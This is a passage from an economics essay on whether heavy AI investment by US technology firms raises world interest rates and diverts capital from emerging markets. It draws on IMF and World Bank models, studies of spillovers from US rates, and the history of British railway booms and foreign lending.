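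Evidence from bond markets is mixed. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the bond manager PIMCO, found that long-term yields fell around the release of new AI models, with about half of the fall coming from the term premium. The neutral rate is the real interest rate at which an economy neither overheats nor slackens. PIMCO suggests that AI makes people nervous about the future, so they save more and want safe assets. A Reuters columnist, however, pointed to share indexes and long-term yields rising together. Yields can rise over several months for many reasons, including oil and deficits, so looking at the days around a release isolates AI's effect better. But a release is news about what AI can do, so we can learn little from it about the effect of a $25 billion bond sale, and markets may have expected most releases anyway.

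### Long bonds, the dollar and shares

Investors can hold only a limited amount of long-term debt. When yields rise by one percentage point, a ten-year bond loses about 8% of its value and a two-year bond only about 2%, so holding many long bonds is much riskier. If hyperscalers issue large amounts of long-term bonds, the funds that normally buy such debt reach their limits and demand a higher term premium (the extra yield for holding long-term debt) before they buy more. All long-term dollar borrowers, including governments, then pay that higher premium. A country that borrows for thirty years would be affected more than one that borrows for two, but countries that switched to short-term debt to save money would have to refinance more often.

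The boom could also strengthen the dollar. Foreigners need dollars to buy American shares and bonds, so the dollar rises if they want more of these assets than before. A stronger dollar increases the debt burden of a government that owes dollars but collects taxes in its own currency. If its dollar debt is 40% of GDP and the dollar rises by 10% against its currency, the debt becomes 44% of GDP without any new borrowing. However, the dollar was weaker in the first year of very heavy AI spending, and the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) listed this among the things that had supported the world economy in the year to April 2026.

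If investors expect high returns from shares in American technology companies, they will also want a higher return before they put money into a Brazilian bank or a Vietnamese factory. Klein (2026) argues in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* that the cost of capital might have to rise to match better returns on new investment, even if AI pushes prices down.

When American shares rise faster than others, global index funds put a smaller share of new savings into emerging markets, though they don't have to sell what they already hold there. Suppose a fund has $60 of every $100 in American shares and $10 in emerging markets. If American shares rise by 20% and other prices stay the same, the fund has $72 in America and $10 in emerging markets, out of $112. Of the next $100 that savers put in, about $8.90 goes to emerging markets instead of $10. AI companies' share of the US stock market rose from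 24% in 2022 to 40% in 2025, according to Aldasoro and colleagues, so this has presumably been happening.

### How the boom can help other countries

A pension fund that wants to keep a fixed 10% of its money in emerging markets reacts to the same rise in American shares in the opposite way from the index fund. It now has $112 and needs $11.20 of it in emerging markets, so it buys another $1.20 there. Rising wealth in the boom region can therefore send money abroad, and which kind of investor dominates has to be measured.

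Investors who have made money also tend to take more risks. The IMF describes financial conditions in the year before the Middle East war as accommodative, meaning borrowing was easy. If optimism takes 0.5 points off a developing country's spread over Treasuries and the boom adds only 0.2 points to the Treasury yield, the country's borrowing cost falls by 0.3 points. It would lose that benefit if technology shares fell, and the Treasury yield might not fall enough to make up for it.

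The boom also affects other countries through trade. In the two-region model, the rest of the world lends to the boom region by shipping it goods. A country with idle factories produces more, earns more and saves part of the extra income, so it can lend abroad without cutting its own investment. A country that is already producing all it can has to consume or invest less to free up the goods. *AI investment cushions global economy against war shocks, says IMF* (Asoodani, 2026) reports that the IMF saw AI spending as a key support for world growth when the war raised energy prices.

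Chip exporters such as Malaysia have done well from the AI boom, while countries that buy AI equipment have had to pay more for it. A country that sells nothing to the AI industry still faces the higher interest rate and gains little beyond any extra trade with the countries that benefit.

Rising share prices also push up the world interest rate in this model, by reducing saving. McKay estimates that Americans spend about 3 cents of every extra dollar of stock wealth, and that this adds between 0.5% and 1% of US GDP to consumption each year. The extra spending helps anyone who exports to America, but it also lowers American saving by roughly 0.13% to 0.26% of world GDP. Combined with the 0.4% of extra investment demand in the example, this raises the world interest rate by about 0.26 to 0.33 percentage points instead of 0.2. The IMF warned in its October 2025 outlook that the boom in both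 investment and consumption could push up the neutral rate (IMF, 2025).

### Capital flows uphill in the IMF's model

Economists at the IMF modeled this problem well before the current boom. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) divides the world into an advanced and a developing region with the same number of workers. The regions differ only in that the advanced one gets more output from the same inputs. Alonso and colleagues set this advantage so that income per person is 15 times as high there, about the gap between the United States and low-income countries.

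Companies use workers, ordinary capital such as buildings, and "robots", a label that covers AI and related technologies in general. Robots can replace workers, and how easily they do so is the most important number in the model, the elasticity of substitution σ. The ratio of robots per worker in the two regions is:

robots per worker, rich / poor = (wage, rich / wage, poor)^σ

If wages are ten times as high in the rich region, companies there use ten times as many robots per worker when σ is 1, and a thousand times as many when σ is 3. High wages make replacing people worthwhile, so the rich region has far more to gain when robot productivity doubles, as it does over four periods in the model.

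Capital then flows from the poor region to the rich one, or "uphill", as economists call it. With σ at 3, the interest rate jumps in both regions, the poor region's stock of ordinary capital shrinks for a long time, and its GDP falls before it recovers. Wages fall further there than in the rich region and recover more slowly. The effect is large partly because capital in the model has to earn the interest rate plus 5% a year for wear, so an increase in the rate from 4% to 5% raises the required return from 9% to 10%. Leaving robots aside, that alone cuts the amount of capital that companies in the poor region want by about 15%.

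In the long run, the rich region's GDP rises by about 39% with σ at 3, and the poor region's rises by much less. But by then households in the poor region have lent a lot of money at high interest, and the income lets them consume more than their region produces.

In a version of the model with a closed capital account, no money could cross the border. The poor region then escaped most of the disruption but lost almost all of the long-run gain in consumption. Interest rates in the rich region rose only slightly more than with open borders, so the poor region's money made little difference there.

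How much of this carries over to the present boom is debatable:

- The result depends on σ. With σ at 1, which is the textbook assumption, both regions benefit equally. The authors cite estimates of between about 2 and 3 for computers, and a rough comparison of wages and industrial robots across countries gave them 1.5 to 3.
- The poor region starts with no foreign debt and becomes a lender. Most poor countries are debtors, so a higher interest rate would cost them money instead of earning it. Households in Malawi do not usually own shares in American data centres either.
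- Investors in the model lend to both regions at the same interest rate and can move money at no cost. Real low-income countries rely mostly on official lenders, which probably shields them from some of the outflow. Emerging markets such as Brazil are closer to the model in this respect, but their incomes are much closer to American ones.
- A robot has to be where the work is. A data centre in Virginia can serve a company in Nairobi, which might get some of the productivity gain without having to finance the machine.
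- Productivity rises in the model as the investment takes place. In the United States, Horwich finds no clear sign of a productivity boom in the national figures so far, so the demand for capital has come well ahead of the extra output.

An extended version adds a problem that does not involve capital flows. If robots mainly replace unskilled workers, the goods that poor countries export become cheaper, and their GDP can fall permanently.

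### Barriers to capital in a divided world

*Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (Toledo and Montes-Rojas, 2026) examines AI and capital flows when political rivalry makes it harder for capital to move. Its model has two large economies, one advanced in AI and one lagging. Households differ in wealth, and companies can borrow up to 75% of the value of their capital in the advanced economy and 50% in the lagging one. Holding foreign bonds costs more as the political distance between the two countries grows.

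When AI technology improves in one country, the return on AI capital there rises and foreign money comes in. The inflow peaks at about 0.85% above its normal level when political distance is low and about 0.51% when it is high. This supports the idea that a boom attracts capital, though only in a model designed to include that mechanism. With moderate rivalry, and AI that replaces workers, the estimated loss from the barriers is equivalent to 0.21% of lifetime consumption in the advanced economy and 1.35% in the lagging one. The lagging economy loses more because it depends more on foreign capital and its companies find it harder to borrow.

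The two models seem to disagree about whether poor countries should want capital to move freely. In the IMF paper, free movement lets money leave for a while, and in the newer paper, barriers keep out the money that a lagging country needs to catch up. Both could be right if money leaves one poor country while a neighbour with a good data centre site attracts it. Toledo and Montes-Rojas find that a third country on good terms with both sides can gain 0.51% of lifetime consumption by acting as a go-between.

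The direction of the effects is plausible, but the paper's numbers deserve little weight. The paper gives the cost of holding foreign bonds as 0.0102 × (1 + 0.0513 × distance), with distance running from 0 to 1. At a distance of 0.9 that comes to about 0.0107, but the reported figure is 0.048. Under the formula, the cost rises by only about 1.5% between the low-rivalry and high-rivalry cases, which is hard to reconcile with a 40% smaller inflow. The model also does not address whether a boom in rich countries takes capital away from poor ones.

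### Is the world running short of saving?

A stronger version of the crowding-out argument holds that demand for capital has surged just as savings are declining. *Is AI crowding out other investment?*, a Project Syndicate essay published by PubAffairs Bruxelles in September 2026, makes this case. The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar one in his 2024 Bloomberg column *AI Could Have a Surprising Effect on Interest Rates*. He argued that borrowing for AI and everything it sets off would grow faster than saving, while ageing societies spent what they had put aside. He called this more a guess than a prediction, and expected the effect to last for several decades, until AI had created enough wealth to replenish the stock of savings.

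A fall in how much people want to save at a given interest rate would indicate a shortage of saving. A shortage cannot show up as a gap between world saving and world investment, because the two are always equal after the fact. A low saving rate does not prove a shortage either, since Rachel (2025) describes subdued net saving and net investment in advanced economies during the long fall in interest rates.

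Ageing is the first possible explanation for dearer capital, but it works too slowly to explain why capital would suddenly become scarce in 2026. Rachel and Smith estimated that a larger share of working-age people in the world population had raised desired saving by 4% of GDP since the 1980s and lowered interest rates by about 0.9 points. They expected roughly half of the recent decline to reverse over the following twenty years. Even if that raised rates by as much as 0.45 points, the increase would average only about 0.02 points a year, though ageing may matter a good deal for interest rates by 2040.

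The American personal saving rate is near its historical low. This is partly an effect of the boom, since people whose shares have gone up feel less need to save, so it would be wrong to treat low household saving as a separate shortage. National saving also depends on companies, which save when they retain profits, and on governments, which reduce it when they run deficits.

An increase in the US deficit of 1% of US GDP reduces world saving by about 0.26% of world GDP if households do not save more in response. With a combined response of 2, that raises the world interest rate by 0.13 points, about two-thirds as much as the $500 billion of extra AI investment. A government that borrows to pay for tax cuts therefore competes with Kenya and Indonesia for savings just as Amazon does, and it is impossible to tell from yields alone whether government or company borrowing caused an increase.

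Saving elsewhere may also be rising. Exporters of chips and memory have had large windfalls, and if they save much of the money, their savings finance part of the boom. The response of saving in the formula would then be larger than the old studies of household behaviour suggest, because it would include saving from income the boom created as well as saving encouraged by higher interest rates.

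## How strongly do US interest rates and market scares reach emerging markets?

If an AI boom raised the world interest rate by 0.2 percentage points, Brazil's borrowing costs might not rise by the same amount. Some past increases in US rates barely affected emerging markets, while others came with capital flight and currency crises. Economists have been trying to explain the difference since the early 1990s, mostly without considering AI.

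### Latin America in the early 1990s

Foreign money returned to Latin America in 1990 after most of a decade of debt crisis. Net inflows rose from an average of about $8 billion a year in the second half of the 1980s to $24 billion in 1990 and $40 billion in 1991. Many people credited economic reforms in the region. Calvo, Leiderman and Reinhart (1992), in *Capital Inflows and Real Exchange Rate Appreciation in Latin America*, agreed that reforms had helped but doubted that they fully explained the inflows, since money was also going to countries that had hardly reformed, and some early reformers had waited years for it.

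They suspected that much of the cause lay in the United States, which was in recession and where the interest rate on three-month bank deposits had fallen from 9.1% in 1989 to 5.8% in 1991. Monthly figures for capital flows were not available, so they instead used central banks' reserves and the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for inflation) for ten countries from 1988 to 1991. Both tend to rise when foreign money arrives.

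They then built the index that best captured what the ten countries' reserves had in common. The index would explain all the variation in reserves if they moved identically everywhere, and little more than a tenth if they were unrelated. It explained 48% in 1988–89 and 67% in 1990–91, and it moved in the opposite direction to the US Treasury bill rate, with a correlation of −0.92. Inflation rates became less alike over the same years, so the ten economies were not converging in every respect.

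*Inflows of Capital to Developing Countries in the 1990s*, a later survey by the same economists, attributed 30% to 60% of the variation in reserves and real exchange rates to foreign factors, depending on the country. But four years is a short period, and American rates fell for most of it while reserves rose. Any two series with steady trends will look closely related, even if neither affects the other.

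The 1980s look more like crowding out. Between 1983 and 1989 the United States drew in large amounts of foreign capital, and Latin America's annual inflows were about $24 billion lower than in 1978–81. But the region's debt crisis had begun in 1982, and lenders would have pulled back regardless of what was happening in the United States.

### A global financial cycle

Rey (2015), in *Dilemma not Trilemma*, makes the broader claim that capital flows, credit and asset prices rise and fall together around the world in a "global financial cycle". The cycle moves with the VIX, an index of how much traders expect American share prices to swing over the next month. The VIX averages about 20 and jumps when investors are frightened. American monetary policy influences the cycle, so the Federal Reserve can affect credit conditions in other countries.

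Textbooks teach that a country with free capital flows can still set its own interest rates if it lets its currency float. Rey argued that it must also manage capital flows to keep control of its monetary policy. Wiemer (2026), in *Trilemma, Dilemma, or Amalgamation?*, objects that Rey documents the global financial cycle thoroughly but assumes this conclusion without proving it. The economists Michael Klein and Jay Shambaugh, discussed in Angry Bear's *Dilemmas, Trilemmas and Difficult Choices*, also challenge Rey's view. They found that even a moderately flexible exchange rate gives a country some monetary independence. If they are right, Brazil can keep its short-term rates down when American rates rise, but its currency will weaken. It has less control over long-term yields, which foreign investors help to set.

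### Why the cause of a rate rise matters

American interest rates can rise because the economy is doing well, or because investors fear inflation and expect the Federal Reserve to tighten. Hoek, Kamin and Yoldas (2020), in *When is Bad News Good News?*, worked out a way to tell the two apart, and updated their estimates in *Are Rising U.S. Interest Rates Destabilizing for Emerging Market Economies?* (2021). Their method has three steps:

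1. Measure how the ten-year Treasury yield changes in a one-hour window around each Federal Reserve meeting and each monthly US jobs report. In so short a time, little else is likely to have moved it.
2. Look at American share prices in the same window. If shares and yields moved in the same direction, count the event as growth news. If they moved in opposite directions, count it as monetary news, meaning news about inflation or the Federal Reserve's intentions.
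3. Compare how bonds, shares and currencies in 22 emerging markets responded over two days to each kind of news, using events from 2010 to early 2021.

| Effect of a one-point rise in the ten-year US yield | Growth news | Monetary news |
|---|---|---|
| Yield on local-currency government bonds | +0.5 to +0.8 points | +1.5 to +2.0 points |
| Currency against the dollar | No clear effect | −9% to −15% |
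| Share prices | No clear effect | −10% to −15% |
| Cost of insuring government debt against default | No clear effect | +1.6 points after Federal Reserve meetings, unclear after jobs reports |

The ranges cover the separate estimates for the two kinds of event. Yields rarely move by a full percentage point in an hour, so these numbers scale up the effects of much smaller moves. The news explains at most 14% of the variation in emerging markets' moves on those days.

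Arteta, Kamin and Ruch studied the same question at the World Bank with monthly data. The fullest account of their work is the World Bank's *Financial Spillovers of Rising U.S. Interest Rates* (2023). Their statistical model predicts American bond yields, share prices and expected inflation from their own recent past, and treats whatever it fails to predict as news. It then divides the news into three kinds according to the direction in which each variable moved:

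| Cause of the rise | US yields | Expected inflation | US share prices | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger growth | Up | Up | Up | A new government spending programme |
| Inflation fears | Up | Up | Down | A broken supply chain |
| A tougher Federal Reserve | Up | Down | Down | An official sounds less tolerant of inflation |

They then estimated the effect of each kind of rise on up to 40 developing countries between 1997 and 2019. After a growth-driven rise, sovereign spreads narrowed, capital flowed in, and shares and currencies gained. After a rise driven by a tougher Federal Reserve, spreads widened, capital flowed out and currencies fell. Rises driven by inflation fears also appeared to do harm, but most of those estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the evidence is firmest for the contrast between growth and a tougher Federal Reserve.

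Both methods sort news by how American share prices moved, and shares in emerging markets tend to follow American ones whatever the reason. Part of the difference may therefore come from investors' general mood rather than from growth. Rate rises driven by growth can also hurt emerging markets. The World Bank attributes the Federal Reserve's 1994 increases mainly to a strengthening economy, but Calvo and colleagues noted that the increases set off sharp falls in several emerging stock markets.

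### Predicting crises

The World Bank's economists also estimated the chance that a developing country would have a debt, banking or currency crisis within a year. It was 3.5% in an average year and 6.6% after a tougher Federal Reserve stance raised two-year US yields by a quarter of a percentage point. They estimated that the same cause had raised yields by about 1.4 points in 2022. For a rise of that size, Brookings' *US interest rate increases and crisis probabilities in developing economies* gives a 55% chance of some kind of crisis in the average country and a 78% chance of a currency crisis.

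These two figures cannot both be right, because a currency crisis is itself a crisis. They come from separately estimated models, which the economists had to extrapolate far beyond the rate increases of 1985–2018. Seven developing countries actually had a currency crisis in 2022. Kalemli-Ozcan and Unsal (2023) found in *Global Transmission of Fed Hikes* that the tightening of 2022–23, unlike earlier ones, had not set off a financial crisis in emerging markets, and pointed to more credible central banks and healthier balance sheets. Most of the damage fell on poorer and more indebted countries. The direction of the World Bank's result is believable, but its crisis odds for a large shock are much too high.

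### What kind of rise would AI cause?

If US yields rose because investors expected AI to make companies far more profitable, share prices would rise too, and both methods would count this as growth news. Emerging markets would probably avoid capital flight, but by Hoek and colleagues' estimates, a one-point rise in the US yield would still add 0.5 to 0.8 points to emerging-market government yields. Even in this mild case, an Indonesian company deciding whether to build a factory would face higher borrowing costs.

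The mild result also depends on trade. Arteta and colleagues found that developing countries' exports rose after growth-driven increases in US interest rates. Countries that sell nothing to the AI industry would miss most of that gain, so the average over past American booms probably understates the harm to them.

The boom could also push up the prices of electricity, memory chips and construction enough that the Federal Reserve responds. US shares might then fall while bond yields rise, the combination that has hurt emerging markets most.

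Heavy bond sales are harder to classify. If technology companies sell so many long-term bonds that investors want a higher term premium, yields rise without any news about growth or inflation. Shares may dip because future profits are worth less at a higher interest rate. Both methods would then classify the rise in yields as monetary news, although the Federal Reserve had done nothing.

The nearest precedent for heavy borrowing by hyperscalers is the "taper tantrum" of 2013, when the Federal Reserve signalled that it would soon buy fewer bonds. In both cases, private investors face the prospect of holding more long-term debt than they had expected. In 2013 the ten-year Treasury yield rose by about a percentage point, while the two-year yield rose very little. Spreads widened most for countries with large deficits in both the government budget and the current account. AI bonds would probably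 have a smaller effect, because the Fed's announcement surprised investors, while hyperscalers publish their spending plans months ahead.

AI could raise yields and share prices while lowering expected inflation, if people think it will make goods and services cheaper. That combination matches none of the World Bank's three causes, so its model would have to split the rise in yields among them.

An AI-driven rise in US interest rates would therefore combine growth news and monetary news, in proportions that could change from month to month. For the 0.2-point increase from the two-region model, Hoek and colleagues' estimates imply a rise in local-currency yields of 0.1 to 0.2 points if it counts as growth news and 0.3 to 0.4 points if it counts as monetary news. The oil shock that came with the war in the Middle East was instead an ordinary inflation scare.

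### Market scares

Lower US interest rates do not always help emerging markets. When several American and European banks got into trouble in March 2023, Treasury yields fell because investors expected weaker growth. The cost of insuring developing countries' debt against default still jumped, especially for governments rated below investment grade.

The IMF's April 2026 study of nonbank investors estimated the effect of market scares using quarterly capital flows to 20 large emerging markets from 2003 to 2025. The method compares quarters within the same country and year, so slow changes such as a country's reforms cannot produce the result (Fendoglu, Khadarina and colleagues, 2026, *Online Annex—Capital Flows to Emerging Markets*). The estimates below cover the period since 2009 and show the effect of a 7-point rise in the VIX, about as much as it rose in early 2022.

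| Type of flow | Fall in the quarter (% of that quarter's GDP) |
|---|---|
| Portfolio debt | about 1 |
| Portfolio debt through investment funds | about 0.8 |
| Bank lending | about 0.8 |
| Portfolio equity | about 0.1 |

The annex measures flows as a share of quarterly GDP, so 1% there is about 0.25% of annual GDP, or $2.5 billion for a country that produces $1 trillion a year. Portfolio debt inflows also average about 1% of quarterly GDP, so a scare of this size roughly cancels a typical quarter's inflow. Debt flows to advanced economies hardly react.

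Many other things also affect these flows. In the IMF's estimates, a typical change in the VIX goes with a change in debt flows about 0.3 times the size of a typical change in those flows. Squaring 0.3 suggests that the VIX accounts for very roughly a tenth of the quarter-to-quarter variation. Rey's cycle may well be real and still leave most of the variation in a given country's flows unexplained.

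When Fendoglu and colleagues controlled for American monetary policy, world growth and conditions in each country, the response of debt flows shrank but did not disappear, while that of bank lending became too small to distinguish from zero.

Debt flows to emerging markets barely respond to the VIX while it is below its average of about 20, but they respond strongly when it is above. A steady boom with calm share prices would therefore not set off this kind of retreat, however much the hyperscalers borrowed. It could draw capital away from emerging markets only through interest rates or by leading investors to choose other bonds over emerging-market ones.

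### Which investors leave first

The IMF also had records of the individual securities held by about 7,000 institutions and 4,000 mutual funds. After the same 7-point rise in the VIX, foreign investors cut their holdings in emerging markets by 0.6 percentage points more than local investors did. That gap is about a third as large as the fall in foreign holdings at the start of the pandemic.

Hedge funds cut their holdings most. They often invest borrowed money, and when prices fall their lenders can demand more collateral, which forces them to sell. Mutual funds came next, because their customers can withdraw money daily. Index funds and exchange-traded funds reacted more than funds whose managers choose what to buy. Foreign insurers and pension funds made no meaningful change on average.

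It is reassuring that insurers and pension funds stay steady in a scare, but they may act differently if a safe American company offers them a better yield for ten years. The IMF measured how investors respond to fear, not to better yields elsewhere, so its estimates cannot settle how much money the hyperscalers' bonds would attract.

Relying on nervous investors raises a borrower's costs. The IMF ranked foreign investors by how strongly they react to the VIX and called the top fifth "flighty". These investors hold about 1% of emerging markets' bonds on average and up to 14% in some countries. A government with one percentage point more of its bonds held by flighty investors sold 28% less debt abroad during market stress and paid a spread about 0.3 percentage points higher. For companies, the figures were 45% and 1.2 percentage points. The relationship presumably weakens at higher shares,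 because the same estimate would imply that governments borrow almost nothing abroad during stress where flighty investors hold 14%.

Governments replaced some of the lost money by selling more bonds at home. Companies could not replace theirs, so they cut investment. A scare that governments get through without much trouble can therefore still leave a country with fewer factories and power stations.

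### Which countries suffer most

According to the World Bank, when a tougher Federal Reserve pushed up American yields, the local-currency yields of governments rated below investment grade rose nearly twice as much. In frontier markets, local-currency yields rose about 50% more than in other emerging markets and spreads rose more than three times as much, though these estimates rest on at most nine countries. Countries that run both budget and current-account deficits are also hit harder, presumably because they have to keep borrowing from foreigners while money is scarce.

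Weaker countries see larger price effects, but not always larger outflows. The World Bank found that investment-grade countries lost more portfolio money than weaker ones, and that their currencies fell further. Its economists suggest that global funds hold more of these countries' bonds because the main indices include them, and so have more to sell. The AI boom might therefore affect Mexico mainly through capital flows and its currency, and Kenya mainly through the yield on its next bond.

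Ample reserves, low public debt and strong institutions reduce the effect of US interest rates and market scares on emerging markets, though researchers disagree about how much. Local pension funds and insurers also help, because a government can borrow from them when foreign investors leave.

Some of the measures that protect developing countries have drawbacks. Several of their central banks raised rates early and quickly in 2021 and 2022, which held down inflation and steadied their currencies. Higher rates can keep foreign lenders from leaving, but they also make it more expensive for local companies to build. About a fifth of developing countries used up more than 15% of their reserves in 2022 to support their currencies.

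## Did the railway booms draw capital away from poorer countries?

Market scares and jumps in American interest rates last for months or a few years, but the AI boom may last much longer. Railways are a better match in that respect, because companies spent heavily on them for years before the trains earned much. Britain, the leading lender of the nineteenth century, built much of its own network in a rush in the 1840s, and between about 1870 and 1914 its investors helped pay for railways on other continents. Only the railways built in Britain competed with foreign borrowers for British savings, which is the kind of competition people now fear from data centres.

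### The British mania of the 1840s

British railway companies needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so the mileage Parliament authorised is a rough gauge of investors' enthusiasm. It rose from 91 miles in 1843 to 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, estimates that private investors, most of them individuals, provided practically all the money. Elsewhere, governments were heavily involved in paying for railways.

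Railway investors paid a deposit on their shares, and the company called for the rest in instalments as work went on. Railway shares began a long fall when the Bank of England raised its lending rate in October 1845, according to *Railway Mania, the Hungry Forties, and the Commercial Crisis of 1847* (2015). But companies kept calling for instalments, and spending peaked two years later.

| Year | GDP (£m) | Railway investment (£m) | Railways as % of GDP | Other investment (£m) |
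|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 459 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 22 |
| 1844 | 506 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 25 |
| 1845 | 537 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 33 |
| 1846 | 580 | 30.0 | 5.2 | 39 |
| 1847 | 604 | 43.9 | 7.3 | 44 |
| 1848 | 580 | 33.1 | 5.7 | 38 |
| 1849 | 588 | 24.8 | 4.2 | 35 |
| 1850 | 534 | 13.1 | 2.5 | 34 |

The table uses Odlyzko's figures, and the last column is total investment minus railways. In 1847 railways took half of all British investment. Investing the same share of GDP in America today as Britain put into railways that year would take about $2.3 trillion a year, roughly three times what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026.

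Other investment doubled between 1843 and 1847, despite the size of the boom. That comparison makes the boom look a little less disruptive than it was, because 1843 came at the end of a depression. Other investment only returned to its 1839 level of about £45 million, in an economy that had grown by a tenth. Some builders and manufacturers may well have gone without funds, but the shortfall was far less than £44 million.

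British savers seem to have funded most of Britain's 1840s railway boom, at least at first. Between 1845 and 1846, total investment rose by £23 million, while the trade deficit widened by only about £1 million. Unless Britain's income from shipping and foreign assets fell substantially, domestic saving must have risen by nearly as much as investment. National income grew by £43 million over the same period, which made it easier to save more.

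Railway spending was slow to stop. Many investors struggled to pay the calls on their shares, and promoters abandoned a lot of schemes, according to the website *Railway Mania*. But companies with half-finished lines usually carried on, since a small return on a finished railway was better than nothing. In 1850, with shareholders in despair, they still spent more than in any year before 1845. Higher interest rates could do little to stop them, and the same is true of AI companies that expect very high returns.

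### The crisis of 1847

Interest rates rose sharply in 1847. The Bank of England's average rate for lending against short-term bills went from 3.1% at the beginning of January to 5.25% in mid-April, and reached 8% during a panic in October.

Britain's accounts for 1847 look much like those of the boom country in the two-region model. Total investment rose by £19 million between 1846 and 1847, and the trade deficit widened by £21 million. But *The Gold Standard and the Bank of England in the Crisis* (Dornbusch and Frenkel, 1984) traces the deficit to the 1846 harvest failures in Ireland and England. Britain had to buy food abroad, imports rose by £25 million, and the price of wheat rose by 28%. Gold left the Bank of England to pay for the imports, and by mid-April the Bank's gold and silver reserves were about 40% lower than at the start of the year.

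The philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill blamed both payments for foreign food and expensive cotton, which took money out of the loan market, and railway companies, which kept drawing on what was left through calls on shareholders and loans. Dornbusch and Frenkel put more weight on the harvest and treat the railway mania as background. They also criticise the Bank for lending freely for too long and then tightening so abruptly that it caused a panic in April.

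The timing also suggests that the harvest, more than the railways, pushed up interest rates. Railway investment rose by £25 million between 1844 and 1846, yet the Bank was still lending at about 3% at the start of 1847. Rates rose steeply only when gold was flowing out. The railways probably made things worse by demanding record sums just as money became scarce, but the railway boom doesn't explain the whole increase from 3% to 8%.

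High interest rates attracted capital to London. The emperor of Russia ordered about £4.5 million of the gold backing the Russian currency to be replaced with home and foreign securities, and much of the money went into British government bonds. About £100,000 in gold coins already loaded on ships for America was unloaded. The emperor's order moved money from a poorer country to a richer one, though he was changing the form of a currency reserve. Dornbusch and Frenkel give no indication that Russia built less as a result.

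### What had happened to foreign lending

British investors had lost money abroad well before the mania began. The London bank Baring Brothers floated the first public loans for Buenos Aires in 1824 and 1825, and Buenos Aires soon defaulted on them, according to *The Baring Crisis in a Mexican Mirror*. Eight American states defaulted during the depression of 1837–43. The economic historians Bordo and Eichengreen find that British investors then shunned the United States for the rest of the decade.

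Foreign lending would therefore have been weak in the 1840s even without the demand for railway shares. Its weakness may have helped cause the railway mania, since investors who no longer trusted American state bonds had money to invest at home. The mania could still have prolonged the slump in foreign lending by giving these investors a reason not to lend abroad again.

Bordo and Eichengreen also list 1847 among the years when the Bank of England raised its rate to stop losing gold, which had serious consequences for lending to the New World. Rate rises in Britain did therefore affect poorer borrowers, but the harvest set off the 1847 episode, and the railways at most made it worse.

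Later decades suggest that a railway boom at home didn't have to stop foreign lending. Britain's net overseas assets grew from about 7% of national wealth in 1850 to 14% in 1870, and another railway mania occurred in the middle of that period. Odlyzko estimates that investors spent about as much money on it as on the mania of the 1840s, though the economy was larger by then. Lending may have dipped in the worst years of the later boom, but figures twenty years apart wouldn't show it.

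### Railways on other continents

After 1870 much of the best land for new railways lay outside Europe. A company planning a line across the Argentine plains might sell £1 million of bonds to British savers in London, then spend some of the money on rails and locomotives from Britain and some on local labour. Argentina would import more than it exported and run a current account deficit, and Britain would run the matching surplus.

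Britain invested heavily abroad between 1870 and 1914, when net foreign investment averaged about a third of everything the country added to its wealth. By 1913, overseas assets made up around 32% of its national wealth, and it held about two-fifths of the world's stock of foreign investment. The United States borrowed from Britain to settle its western territories after the Civil War. Canada, Argentina and Australia also borrowed heavily from Britain, and British money financed some of India's railways.

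British investors had good reasons to invest abroad. Goetzmann and Ukhov calculate in *British Investment Overseas 1870-1913* that foreign assets paid more than British ones and spread investors' risks. The lower risk alone would have justified holding some foreign assets, even if they had paid no more than the equivalent British ones.

A technology boom can thus send capital abroad, but Clemens and Williamson (2004), in *Wealth bias in the first global capital market boom, 1870-1913*, find that very little of this capital went to poor countries, whether or not they were colonies. About two-thirds went to the labour-scarce New World, which had a tenth of the world's population. Asia and Africa had nearly two-thirds of the population and got about a quarter of the capital, so the New World received roughly 17 times as much per person. French and German investors preferred European borrowers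 to American ones, but sent similarly small shares to Asia and Africa.

The main debtors were newly settled countries, which were not poor by the standards of the time, since their income per head was never far below European levels. Argentina in 1885 could fairly be called an emerging market, but it had more in common with Canada than with India.

### Why the poorest countries got so little

In 1990 the economist Robert Lucas asked why capital doesn't flow from rich countries to poor ones, where it is scarce and ought to earn more. Clemens and Williamson used British lending to test two answers. One is that investments in poor countries would have paid well, but problems in the capital market, such as unenforceable contracts or exchange-rate risk, kept investors away. The other is that the investments would not have paid, because poor countries lacked something that capital needs to be productive.

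Their sample of 34 countries received 92% of British capital exports. An earlier version of the study, Clemens and Williamson's *Where did British Foreign Capital Go?*, explains the method:

1. Divide 1870–1913 into six periods and calculate each country's share of all the capital that Britain exported in each period.
2. Check whether richer countries received larger shares, allowing only for population. They did.
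3. Add measures of capital market problems (tariffs, shipping costs, colonial status, whether the country was on the gold standard) and of how productive capital was likely to be (natural resources, schooling, immigration, population growth).
4. See whether income still matters. If it doesn't, the added measures account for the bias towards rich countries.

From the mid-1890s income no longer mattered once the other measures were in. The strength of each influence in 1907–13 can be compared by asking how far a country's share moved, in standard deviations, when the influence changed by one standard deviation:

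| Influence, 1907–13 | Size of effect |
|---|---|
| Children enrolled in primary school | 0.92 |
| Raw materials and food as a share of exports | 0.81 |
| Immigration | 0.51 |
| Transport costs | 0.36 |
| Population growth | 0.30 |

Of these, only transport costs count as a capital market problem, and they reduced a country's share. Colonial status and the gold standard had no detectable effect. Esteves's *Between imperialism and capitalism* finds that German capital followed recipients' long-term growth prospects as much as British capital did.

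The explanation is weaker before the mid-1890s, when richer countries received more British money even after Clemens and Williamson allowed for all their other measures. They suspect that the market was then too thin for a clear pattern to emerge. Natural resources mattered in only two of the six periods when they were measured by land area instead of export share. Loans to governments followed wars more than anything else, so the test of productivity works mainly for private borrowers.

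The study can't show whether poor countries lost capital to booms elsewhere. It uses shares of British lending, so it leaves out whatever made the total rise or fall, including conditions in Britain. A good return in one country also doesn't rule out a loss of capital for another. An investor who chose a Canadian railway over an Indian one because Canada had more land per worker behaved as Clemens and Williamson would predict, but the Indian railway still had to find another backer.

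In the same data, British lending to a government tended to raise private investment in that country over the following five years, while private investment had no such effect on government borrowing. Ports and other public works built with the loans presumably made private projects more profitable. If so, a country whose government can't borrow during a boom may also lose some private investment afterwards.

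### When Britain built at home, it lent less abroad

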